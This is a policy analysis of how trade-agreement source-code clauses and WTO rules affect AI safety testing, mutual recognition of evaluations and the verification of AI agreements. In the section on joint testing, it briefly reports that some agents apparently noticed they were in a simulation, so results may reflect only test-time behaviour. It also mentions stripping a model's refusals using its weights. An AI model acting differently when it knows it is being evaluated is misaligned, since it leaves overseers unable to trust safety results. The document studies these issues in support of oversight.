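A safety test that complies with WTO rules can still violate a smaller trade agreement. Over the past decade, many governments have signed digital trade chapters that bar them from demanding a foreign company's source code, the instructions its programmers write, as a condition of selling software in their market. The drafters wanted to prevent demands like those in China's 2014 guidelines on bank software, because a government that collects trade secrets can pass them to local competitors. DFAT's *Chapter Summary* (2016), a fact sheet from Australia's foreign ministry, presented this restriction as protection for Australian software exporters.

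Most tests of an AI model involve only sending it questions and reading the answers, which doesn't reveal any source code. For a fuller inspection, a regulator might also want the model's weights, the parameters set during training. With the weights, testers could remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and see what a thief could use it for. The regulator might also want the training code, to learn what the developer did to make the model safe, and the developer's internal test records, in case the company found a danger and didn't disclose it.

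### The wording in three agreements

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement among Japan, Canada, Australia, the UK and other countries, mostly around the Pacific. According to the text in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, Article 14.17 bars members from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member country "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of that software. The article covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and has no exception for investigations.

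A public chatbot app probably counts as mass-market software, while a model built for one bank probably doesn't. The CPTPP clause also protects only companies from member countries. The United States, China and France aren't members, so most leading AI developers get no direct protection. The clause would protect Cohere, a Canadian developer, if the UK demanded its code.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) protects source code more broadly. The official text in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) has no mass-market limit, and Article 19.16 also covers any "algorithm expressed in that source code". But a regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as it guards against leaks. The chapter doesn't apply to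 government procurement, so it doesn't limit what a ministry can ask for when it buys an AI system.

The United States and Japan copied this clause almost word for word in their 2019 *Agreement Between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2019). Under USMCA the company makes its code available "to the regulatory body". The US-Japan text omits those words, a small difference that could matter for AI because it would make it easier for a regulator to use an outside laboratory. The US-Japan agreement binds its parties loosely, since each government may take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, either can leave with four months' notice, and there is no procedure for settling disputes.

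### What a regulator could demand before release

Weights probably fall outside all three clauses. Programmers don't write them, and a developer usually stores them in a separate file from the code that runs the model. USMCA protects an algorithm, which it defines as "a defined sequence of steps", only if it is expressed in the source code. Weights arguably help define the steps a model takes, but they usually aren't in the source code. A developer's lawyer would answer that the weights are now the most valuable secret in the product and that the drafters meant to protect such secrets. Few trade negotiators had any reason to think about weights in 2018, when the three governments signed USMCA.

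Training code is source code, but the clauses only forbid governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition for selling that program or a product containing it. A chatbot doesn't contain the code used to train it. On a literal reading, a regulator could therefore ask for the training code before release, but not for the code that runs the chatbot or filters its answers. A judge might find this distinction too clever. Internal test records are the easiest for a regulator to demand, since a report on whether a model helped someone make a virus is neither source code nor an algorithm.

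If a regulator does need protected code before release, the outcome under USMCA depends on the word "specific" in the exception for inspections and examinations. Suppose a law requires an examination of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator could argue that it examines one named model at a time, and that "inspection" and "examination" ordinarily cover routine supervision, such as a bank examiner's visit. The developer could reply that the ban would prohibit very little if a routine check before every sale counted as specific, and this is probably the better argument.

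A government could try to avoid the problem by not making access a condition of sale. It could let the developer release the model, require access within 30 days and fine any company that refuses. This works tolerably well for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off, but it fails if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

General exceptions offer another defence. Allen, Simon and colleagues point out in *The Next Digital Trade Framework* that the CPTPP's digital rules are subject to general and security exceptions elsewhere in the agreement. USMCA and the US-Japan agreement also borrow exceptions from GATS, so a government would have to show that its demand was necessary, as it would in a WTO case. No government appears to have brought a dispute under any of these source code clauses, so these readings are untested.

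### The AI Act's access powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators access to models mostly after release. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents, including the results of their own tests, and give them to the European Commission on request. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if those documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers apply from August 2026, and the EU's delay to the AI Act did not change that date.

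The Commission must give reasons for each request and keep what it learns confidential. Such requests are close to the specific examinations that USMCA allows, so the AI Act would probably comply with a source code clause like USMCA's. The EU has no binding clause of this kind with the United States or China, so American officials who object to a request for a model's code would have to rely on WTO rules or Section 301.

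The EU has also signed source-code clauses with other countries. Its 2020 agreement with the UK exempts regulators who need source code to enforce laws on the safety of people online. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in 2025, extends the protection to algorithms and machine-learning models, according to Allen and colleagues, so its clause is the most likely to cover model weights. That clause keeps exceptions for investigations, inspections and enforcement.

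### How the American position moved

The United States tried for years to spread the clause. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* describes the two agreements' digital rules as the most detailed proposals in the WTO's e-commerce talks, which a group of members began in 2019.

In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting rules on source code and the free flow of data in those talks, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology companies. Consumer groups had campaigned for the change and many Democrats welcomed it, but business groups were furious. Public Citizen, one of the consumer groups, argues that technology lobbyists had written these clauses into trade policy to pre-empt domestic regulation of their industry.

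The talks continued without the clause. The officials leading them called their February 2024 draft, the WTO's *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2024), "a sound basis" for consensus. The version they completed in July covered subjects such as electronic signatures and spam, but not source code. The United States didn't endorse it. Even without the disputed clauses, the agreement hasn't been added to the WTO's rulebook, because that requires every member's consent.

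At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, members failed to renew a ban, first adopted in 1998, on customs duties on electronic transmissions. According to Allen and colleagues, 66 members then agreed to keep the ban among themselves. The EU and the CPTPP countries also issued a joint statement there on 27 March, promising to work towards a digital trade agreement that would cover economies worth $35 trillion. The statement isn't binding, and its only instruction to officials was to draw up work plans.

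If those countries reach an agreement, it will probably include a source code clause, because both sides already use one. Allen and colleagues suggest the EU-Singapore version as a possible template. That would bring machine-learning models under the clause in many more countries, but it would also include an exception for inspections, which the CPTPP lacks. They expect the security exception to be harder to settle. The CPTPP's exception lets each government judge what its security requires, while the EU's agreements tie that judgment to a list of situations such as war. The CPTPP's wider exception would give a member more freedom to inspect a model, but also to ignore the rest of the agreement.

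### Malaysia's broader promise

The Trump administration has brought back the source code clause through a series of "agreements on reciprocal trade", short deals in which a partner accepts a list of American demands and the United States sets a tariff rate on the partner's goods. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, compares the agreements with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten contain a broader version of the clause than USMCA does.

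Malaysia signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* in October 2025. Under Article 3.4 of the text published by its trade ministry, MITI, Malaysia may not require American companies to hand over or give access to any "technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Model weights are plainly proprietary knowledge, training code describes a production process, and a company would call its internal test records proprietary too. Even early access to an unreleased model might count as access to a particular technology. CCIA describes these clauses as preventing regulators from using "licensing, certification, or market entry requirements" to force disclosure, and a mandatory AI safety test that includes the weights would fit that description.

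The exceptions haven't expanded to match. Malaysia may demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or examination, but the exception doesn't mention weights or test records. A sensible reading would let a regulator see test reports too, since it would be odd to allow access only to the code. Other exceptions cover software in critical infrastructure and "prudential reasons", which a footnote confines to financial services. The statement that Malaysia has "the right to regulate in the public interest" is in a footnote to a different article, on discrimination.

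The promise is also one-sided, because Malaysia gives up the power to make these demands of American companies and the United States makes no similar commitment.

| Agreement | Weights before release | Training code before release | Test records before release | Source code in a specific investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Only under general exceptions |
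| USMCA, US-Japan | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU-Singapore | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| US-Malaysia | Barred | Barred | Probably barred | Allowed |

Another article requires Malaysia to let in American goods that have passed American or international checks, "without additional conformity assessment requirements". The rule covers goods, so it could stop Malaysia from testing the AI in an American medical scanner but probably not from testing a chatbot. Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malaysian officials would have to consider this requirement before joining, for example, a Chinese scheme for testing AI models.

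The agreement does not bind Malaysia yet, because it takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have finished their legal procedures. In July 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government would assess the deal and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported that tariff talks will continue into the first quarter of 2027 and that Malaysia wants to keep the total tariff on its goods to 19% or less.

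Malaysia has less reason to ratify its trade agreement with the United States than it had when it signed. The deal rewarded Malaysia with a lower rate on the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) also lets the United States add tariffs for unfair trade practices regardless of what Malaysia has promised. USTR's November proposal offered Malaysia no lower rate for having a deal.

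### What the trade figures can show

Trade agreements also contain milder language about AI, and economists have tried to measure its effects. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* (Sisto and van der Marel, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, covers 137 preferential trade agreements with 537 AI-related provisions, about 40% of them non-binding. Binding provisions were associated with roughly 13% more trade in industries that use a lot of AI, and non-binding ones with roughly 12% more.

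The study uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and how close their relationship is. It adjusts for each country's overall yearly ups and downs and for the long-run trend in trade between each pair, then tests whether agreements with more of these provisions went with extra trade in AI-heavy industries in particular. This careful design rules out simple explanations, such as rich countries both signing more agreements and trading more.

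The study can't show that the clauses caused the growth in trade. Governments tend to sign digital agreements with partners whose digital trade they expect to grow quickly, and agreements with many digital clauses usually contain other useful provisions. Tests for rises in trade that came too early or too late help, but no test can measure what negotiators expected. The similar results for binding and non-binding clauses are also ambiguous. Non-binding clauses may work nearly as well because officials who meet regularly sort out small problems. Or perhaps neither kind does much, and both appear in agreements between countries that were growing closer anyway.

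The study uses "AI-related" broadly, to include provisions on customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection and intellectual property, in agreements that go back to 2000. Only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements mention AI explicitly, according to a WTO estimate cited in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025). The study also measured AI use with a European survey from 2021, so the AI-heavy industries may just be the ones that use computers heavily. It is therefore decent evidence that digital clauses and digital trade are associated, but not evidence about whether a clause on AI safety would make anyone safer.

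### Should AI rules go into trade agreements?

Kushe and Mugdha think trade agreements are the only practical way to build binding AI cooperation for now. The United States, the EU and China disagree too much for a global treaty, and one WTO member can block a deal among the others. Two countries can finish a trade agreement on their own, and it comes with committees and usually a way to settle disputes, which most AI declarations lack. The first agreement with a separate article on AI, between Australia and Singapore in 2020, contained only promises to cooperate on AI. Kushe and Mugdha want later agreements to set dates for turning such promises into obligations, and to create a standing committee that could update technical annexes and carry out joint audits. They would also require governments to tell each other about AI safety incidents, and would make clear that source code clauses don't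 block requests for information on a system's security.

Others want to build on existing agreements. PECC (2025), a policy network for Pacific economies, recommended that the CPTPP use the WTO's e-commerce text as its minimum standard and add AI governance.

Critics worry that trade agreements settle the rules too early. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* argues that Article 19.16 of USMCA (CUSMA in Canada) could impede AI regulation in all three countries. That overstates the article's effect, since it probably doesn't cover weights or test records and probably allows specific inspections. But AI regulators have this room partly by luck, because the drafters were thinking of ordinary software and happened to choose words that don't fit weights well. The Malaysian clause shows that a few more words could easily close this gap, and changing that clause would need American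 consent.

Small countries have the least say over such wording. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) scored AI-relevant rules in 16 agreements covering 50 countries and found that a few governments write the templates and most others adopt them. Binding rules were most common on moving data across borders and on where companies keep their servers. Safety testing wasn't among the five subjects scored. If that pattern holds, a typical country will have made binding commitments not to restrict where foreign AI companies send and store data before it has decided how to test their models.

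The disagreement depends largely on the kind of clause. A promise to report incidents or to hold regular talks between testing institutes does little harm if it is badly designed, because governments can go beyond it. A ban on demanding access does harm if the drafters misjudge what inspectors will need, and the best methods for inspecting models are still changing quickly. Trade agreements look like a reasonable place for such promises, but negotiators would do better to wait before agreeing to bans, or at least to write the safety exception at the same time.

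The USMCA review offers an early chance to clarify these rules. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from an association of trade compliance professionals, mentions a possible side letter on source code and model weights, though it found no government text. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours strong digital trade rules, counts the ban on forced disclosure of code and algorithms among the chapter's most important commitments. If a side letter classed weights as source code, it would extend the ban to the part of a model that inspectors most want to see. If it instead allowed safety examinations before release, it would settle the argument over the word "specific" in the regulators' favour.

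## Could rival blocs accept each other's AI safety evaluations?

If one government accepts another's test of an AI model, fewer officials see the developer's secrets, and the developer pays for one test instead of two. Trade law allows this and sometimes pushes governments towards it. Unreliable test results and mistrust are bigger obstacles than trade law, especially between the United States and China.

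### Accepting a rule and accepting a test

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* treats foreign rules and foreign tests separately. Article 2.7 covers the acceptance of foreign rules, which trade officials call equivalence. Suppose, as an invented example, that the EU requires a model to refuse at least 99 of every 100 requests for help with making a virus, while the United States requires only 97 but makes the developer monitor its users. The EU would have to give "positive consideration" to accepting the American rules, but could refuse if it doubted that they gave enough protection.

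Article 6.1, which covers tests, goes further. Under it, the EU would keep its limit of 99 but let an American laboratory count the refusals. Members must accept foreign results "whenever possible", even from procedures unlike their own, if they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They may first ask for talks about the laboratory's competence, and may limit acceptance to laboratories that the exporting government has named. An EU official therefore couldn't reject a report just because it came from an American laboratory, but would have broad discretion to question the test procedure or the laboratory's competence.

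Article 6.3 only encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements. A WTO (2014) booklet on the agreement includes the TBT Committee's list of ways to accept foreign results, some of which need no treaty. For example, laboratories can make voluntary arrangements with each other, or a government can decide on its own to accept another country's results.

Article VII of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) allows, but does not require, a member to recognise certificates granted in another country, either by agreement or on its own initiative.

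### What would the EU owe China or Brazil?

If the EU accepted American test results, American developers would get into the European market faster than Chinese or Brazilian ones. That looks like a breach of most-favoured-nation treatment, which GATS requires members to give "immediately and unconditionally".

GATS Article VII mostly answers this question for services. The WTO lists recognition among the main permitted departures from most-favoured-nation treatment, subject to conditions. If the EU negotiated a recognition agreement with the United States, it would have to tell other members before the talks became substantive, then give interested countries an adequate opportunity to join the agreement or negotiate a similar one. If it recognised American results without an agreement, it would have to let any other member try to show that its own results deserved the same. *How Does It Feel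 to Be on Your Own*, a law article on these agreements, calls this the "openness clause". A country such as Brazil could therefore make its case, but the EU would not have to recognise its results.

Article VII covers the certification of "services suppliers", such as foreign doctors or accountants, but an AI safety evaluation usually certifies a model. A panel might therefore decide that the article doesn't cover certificates for models. The EU would then be bound by the full most-favoured-nation duty and could rely only on the general exceptions. It could reduce this risk by approving developers instead of models, with tests of their models as one condition of approval.

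The TBT Agreement has no clause like GATS Article VII, and lawyers disagree about whether two members can recognise each other's evaluations without offering the same treatment to every other member. Articles 2.1 and 5.1.1 both require most-favoured-nation treatment, as does GATT. One side argues that a two-country agreement must be lawful, because Article 6.3 would make little sense if members had to extend every such agreement to everyone. They add that Article 5.1.1 protects only suppliers in "a comparable situation", and that suppliers from a country whose laboratories nobody has checked aren't in one. The other side replies that the GATT duty is unconditional and that the TBT Agreement's drafters could have written an exception, as the GATS drafters did. No panel has ruled on the question.

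Article 6.1 probably matters more than this dispute, because it applies to every member, including those without an agreement. Brazil could send the EU its own test reports and ask for the same examination American reports had received. The EU might reject the reports after examining them fairly, but refusing to examine them would be very hard to defend.

Governments can also avoid much of the problem by recognising laboratories regardless of where the product comes from. If a Brazilian developer can send its model to the same American laboratory, it gets the same shortcut as an American developer. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand once covered only products made in the signatory countries, but the parties later dropped that limit. A Chinese developer would benefit little from such equal treatment in practice, since it would be reluctant to send an unreleased model to an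 American laboratory.

### Foreign assessors under the AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act already allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that EU governments approve to certify products. The EU must first have an agreement with the body's home country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

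The European Commission's *Recital 127* page gives the reasoning, citing the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. It says the Commission should "actively explore" ways to recognise foreign results and should pursue agreements with other countries. Article 39 took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the EU doesn't appear to have concluded such an agreement for AI yet. It has little reason to hurry because it has postponed the high-risk rules.

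The requirement for an agreement may be open to challenge. Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement makes acceptance depend on whether the EU is satisfied with the foreign procedure, and mentions talks only as something that "may be necessary". A Chinese laboratory that met every other requirement could argue that the lack of a treaty isn't a good enough reason to refuse its results. The EU would have the fairly strong reply that it can't supervise a laboratory in another country without that country's consent.

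Article 39 has limited reach because it belongs to the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, most of which don't need an outside assessor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the requirements for assessors depend on the type of assessment. Approval to assess one type of system may therefore not be enough for another.

The most powerful general-purpose models fall under a different chapter, which has no certification step that a foreign laboratory could carry out instead. The Commission could still read a foreign AI safety institute's report and decide not to repeat the test. That would be a kind of recognition without a treaty, but the developer couldn't count on it.

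### Six sectors, one agreement

The EU and the United States tried mutual recognition on a large scale in 1998. Their agreement covered six sectors, several of which had different American regulators.

| Sector | American regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Worked |
| Electromagnetic interference | FCC | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | Came into operation, but little used |
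| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Failed; the EU suspended it |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Never fully operated |
| Medicine factory inspections | FDA | Stalled, then restarted in 2017 |

Telecoms equipment and interference were the easiest sectors because their rules are mostly numerical limits. Two competent laboratories measuring the radio noise from the same computer should get nearly the same result. The agreement also suited the FCC, which wanted private bodies to take over some of its certification work.

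OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, already had a system for approving the laboratories that test electrical equipment used at work, and it insisted on assessing each European laboratory through that system. The European side thought the agreement had promised that European governments could choose the laboratories. Trade negotiators had signed for both sides, but they couldn't order OSHA to accept laboratories it hadn't assessed.

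The same problem delayed the part on medicines, which was meant to let the FDA and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA first had to judge the inspectorates of 15 member states, which had different staff and practices, and it hadn't finished when the three-year transition ended in 2001. For the next decade, both sides kept sending inspectors to factories that the other had already visited.

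Three things had changed by 2017. The FDA needed help from foreign inspectors, because many of the factories supplying American patients were in India and China, and its own inspectors couldn't visit those while they were visiting good factories in Germany. In 2012 Congress had given the FDA clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, FDA staff joined European audits and watched the inspectors work, which gave them better evidence than documents could.

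In August 2017 the FDA promised to share full inspection reports with the EU, including trade secrets. Before that, Europeans had received reports with the confidential parts blacked out, which made them difficult to rely on. The revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight member states, and the FDA added the rest one by one until it had recognised all 28 in July 2019.

Two friendly governments needed about 20 years to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, even though regulators had been doing such inspections for decades. Once the FDA wanted mutual acceptance, the work took about five years. That figure is more encouraging, but it applies only if both sides already know what a good inspection looks like.

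### Common Criteria and the OECD's chemical data

More than 30 countries also belong to an arrangement to accept each other's security certificates for computer products such as firewalls. The certificates are based on the Common Criteria, a shared set of methods for checking whether products resist attack. The methods define seven levels of assurance. At the lower levels, evaluators mostly test the product and read its design documents. From the fourth level, they also examine source code.

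Members once accepted certificates up to the fourth level. In 2014 they lowered the limit to the second, because evaluations at the higher levels had proved slow and hard to compare. They made an exception for product types where they had agreed on detailed common tests. A smaller group of European governments kept a separate arrangement that recognises higher levels, and the EU has since turned it into an EU-wide scheme.

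The United States belongs to the wider Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, as do many EU member states, Japan, India and South Korea. Neither the EU as a body nor China is a member. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard and issues its own certificates, but members don't have to accept them. A shared method therefore hasn't been enough to bring China in.

Some members of the arrangement accept certificates but don't issue them. This role might suit countries that want a say in AI testing but can't yet run large evaluations. Kenya's institute, for example, has a permanent team and a long-term mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing.

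The OECD has gone furthest, with a system for chemical safety data that dates from 1981. If a laboratory tests a pesticide using the OECD's methods and its rules for good laboratory practice, every participating government must accept the data. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide. The OECD estimated in 2019 that avoiding repeat tests saved governments and companies over 300 million euros a year. Brazil and India, which aren't OECD members, have joined the system, but China hasn't.

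The rules on laboratories were a response to a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large testing company, had faked results from animal studies that regulators had relied on. Each participating government now inspects the laboratories in its own country, and teams from other participating countries check the quality of its inspections. A government that accepts a foreign study is therefore relying on a fixed method, an inspected laboratory and an inspector whom other governments have checked.

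AI safety evaluation has the beginnings of a method but almost nothing else that mutual recognition requires. Laboratory accreditation is the closest thing to a shared foundation. Speakers at a WTO session in March 2026 called it essential to mutual recognition, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, counts membership of the international accreditation arrangements as part of a country's capacity for cross-border work on AI. American and Chinese accreditors both belong to the arrangement for laboratories. But accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a method properly, and governments haven't yet agreed on a method for deciding whether a chatbot would help someone make a virus.

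### How far do AI test results agree?

The joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes give the best evidence, because several governments' testers worked on the same models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the United States'.

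The three teams then shared their code and the model's full answers, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The remaining gap of 1.6 points is small, but with a pass mark of 95%, the model would still have narrowly failed the UK's test and passed the other two.

The gap was wider on a reading test, though neither team made an error. The American team spent more time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. The British team used simple instructions, and the model scored 73.3. In a test for dangerous abilities, a laboratory that makes less effort will report a safer model, so a government that wants its companies to pass can easily help them without faking results.

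Other settings mattered less than one might expect. In the third exercise, on AI agents, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran computer security tasks with matching settings, then changed one setting at a time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* found no significant difference from rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools. More randomness in the answers lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of tasks mattered most. The exercise used two open models from 2025 and public tasks, so the results may not hold for stronger models, but they suggest that governments could agree on a fairly short list of settings to control.

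Chance was a bigger problem. On one set of 79 tasks, a model that tried each task ten times solved 45 on some attempts but not others. The second model was inconsistent on 39. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network on one attempt in five. If two laboratories each run the test once, they will disagree 32% of the time. If each runs it ten times and counts any success as a failed safety test, each has an 89% chance of catching the problem. An agreement that doesn't fix the number of attempts leaves much of the result to chance.

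Testers often use a second AI model to judge answers, because people can't read them all. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second exercise, which covered ten languages, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language, and the judges were usually more lenient than people.

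Sometimes laws differ too. One question tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. Such disagreements will be common in tests about copyright, privacy or fairness, but should be rare in tests for help with making a virus. That makes the virus tests better candidates for recognition, even though they are harder to run.

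Even perfect agreement between laboratories wouldn't show that their tests were right. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), on the OECD's AI policy site, cites an international expert report that found current techniques often fail to predict how models behave in real use. Some agents in the third exercise appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, so two laboratories could get the same results and still learn only how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

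### Updates, secrets and dangerous answers

Model updates are a bigger problem for a foreign certificate than for a domestic one, because a tester abroad may not hear about an update. A certificate could name the exact version, tools and safety filters that the laboratory tested, and lapse when any of them changes significantly. However, the exporting and importing governments might disagree about which changes are significant.

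Under the medicines agreement, inspectors approve a factory and its procedures, and the approval covers many batches. Governments could similarly recognise each other's inspections of how a developer tests its models, and each inspection would remain valid through ordinary updates to those models. This would also fit the wording of GATS Article VII, since the developer is the service supplier. But good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, so a government would probably want separate tests of any much more capable model.

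Evaluation results also depend on how much access the evaluator has. A developer might give its home institute a version without the safety filters and give a foreign laboratory only the public one. The home institute could find that the model gives useful advice on making a weapon, while the foreign laboratory finds that it always refuses. Both reports would be accurate, but a government would need the home institute's report to judge what could happen if somebody stole the model.

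Testers with more access learn more secrets. The TBT Agreement's duty to protect those secrets does little to reassure a developer who distrusts the foreign government itself. Even allies have to be careful, and *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) discusses the risks and benefits of sharing information with the rest of the network.

Some test results are also dangerous to share. If a model gave dangerous advice about viruses during a test, the full record would contain that advice. The American agency responsible for nuclear weapons has helped Anthropic check its models for nuclear knowledge, and much of the detail about such checks is secret. The OECD's system for chemicals works because officials can read the whole study, but for the most serious AI tests, the importing government might see only a conclusion.

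Watching the testers could partly make up for this. Before the Common Criteria countries let a new member issue certificates, their experts observe it carrying out an evaluation, much as FDA staff observed European inspectors. Visiting experts could watch an AI laboratory run a harmless test with the same staff and equipment it uses for secret tests.

### Three levels for the United States and China

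The United States and China could start with shared evaluation methods, then exchange summaries of results, and finally accept each other's certificates. These steps differ greatly in difficulty.

To share methods, the American and Chinese governments would each publish how they test for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Both would then run the same harmless questions on two models whose weights anyone can download, one American and one Chinese, and compare the scores. This could fit easily into the two governments' current dialogue, since the American side has already proposed exchanging testing practices.

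The main obstacle is scientific. The two sides would need to agree on how many attempts to allow, how much effort to spend and how to judge the results, as the three institutes did in 2024. They could start with guidance from the network, now called NAAIMES, although China isn't a member. That guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers only automated tests that use existing questions, so it would leave out many of the most useful tests, such as having experts spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model.

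Law hardly matters when rivals agree on common protocols, and trust matters only a little, because neither side reveals a secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also judges common protocols easier for rivals than joint evaluations. Some rivalry would remain, because each government would like its own method adopted worldwide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

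The two governments would also have to leave out some subjects. China's standard for testing generative AI services lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", which no American institute would test for.

Rival governments could exchange one-page summaries after testing major new models. Each summary would cover which dangers the government had tested for, how hard it had tried to find them and roughly what it found. The result might be one of three bands: the model gives no useful help in causing harm, some help to an expert, or substantial help to a beginner. Neither side would have to act on the other's summary.

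Bands make the science easier because small differences in scores rarely matter. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, two boundaries divide them into three bands, and two laboratories' scores for the same model can differ by up to 5 points. If models' scores are spread evenly over the range, about one model in five would fall close enough to a boundary for the laboratories to place it in different bands.

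Trust becomes the main obstacle. A summary that reports strong hacking skills would be useful to a rival's military, so governments have a reason to leave such results out. They also have a reason to publicise bad results about the other side. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, in its tests, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and easier to hijack than American ones. The US commerce secretary used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but Chinese officials would expect their own summaries to be used the same way.

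The United States could also check China's evaluations more easily than China could check American ones. Many leading Chinese models are free to download, so American testers can examine them without asking permission. The strongest American models run only on their developers' servers, so China would have to take more of the American results on trust.

Law is a smaller obstacle at this level. American developers give CAISI access voluntarily, and American law punishes officials who disclose companies' trade secrets without authority. To share those secrets, the government would need the developers' consent or a new law, like the one that helped the FDA.

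If two countries accepted each other's certificates, each would let a model onto its market once a laboratory in the other had passed it. This would require reliable tests and a great deal of trust. Trust is the larger problem because a mistake could let a dangerous model in.

The United States has recently become less willing to accept test results from some Chinese laboratories. For years the FCC let laboratories in China test electronic devices for the American market, and it estimated that they tested about three quarters of those devices. In May 2025 it voted to bar laboratories that the Chinese government or certain Chinese companies control. If the United States won't trust such laboratories to measure radio interference from consumer electronics, it is unlikely to trust them to test whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

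WTO rules would allow the United States and China to accept each other's certificates, although other members could ask for similar treatment. The bigger legal difficulty is that the United States has no mandatory test that a Chinese certificate could replace, while China's test includes political content. The commercial benefit would also be small, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China.

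Certificates make more sense where companies already trade. For instance, Chinese manufacturers sell medical scanners in Europe, and scanners increasingly contain AI. European certification companies have run laboratories in China for years, and the AI Act lets a notified body use a subsidiary or subcontractor if the notified body takes full responsibility for the work. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore have much of the testing done near its factory without an agreement between the EU and China.

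## Would trade law get in the way of checking that an AI agreement is kept?

A foreign laboratory's certificate describes how one model behaved in a test, so it can't show a government whether a rival is training another model at a site nobody has inspected. Verifying an agreement to limit the most dangerous training would require checks on chips and data centres. Trade law allows most of this, but it restricts refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, and verification would probably depend on such refusals.

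### What checking would involve

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread one training run across many small data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and reached a similar conclusion. They describe six largely independent ways to catch a violation, several of which need devices that nobody has built or thoroughly tested.

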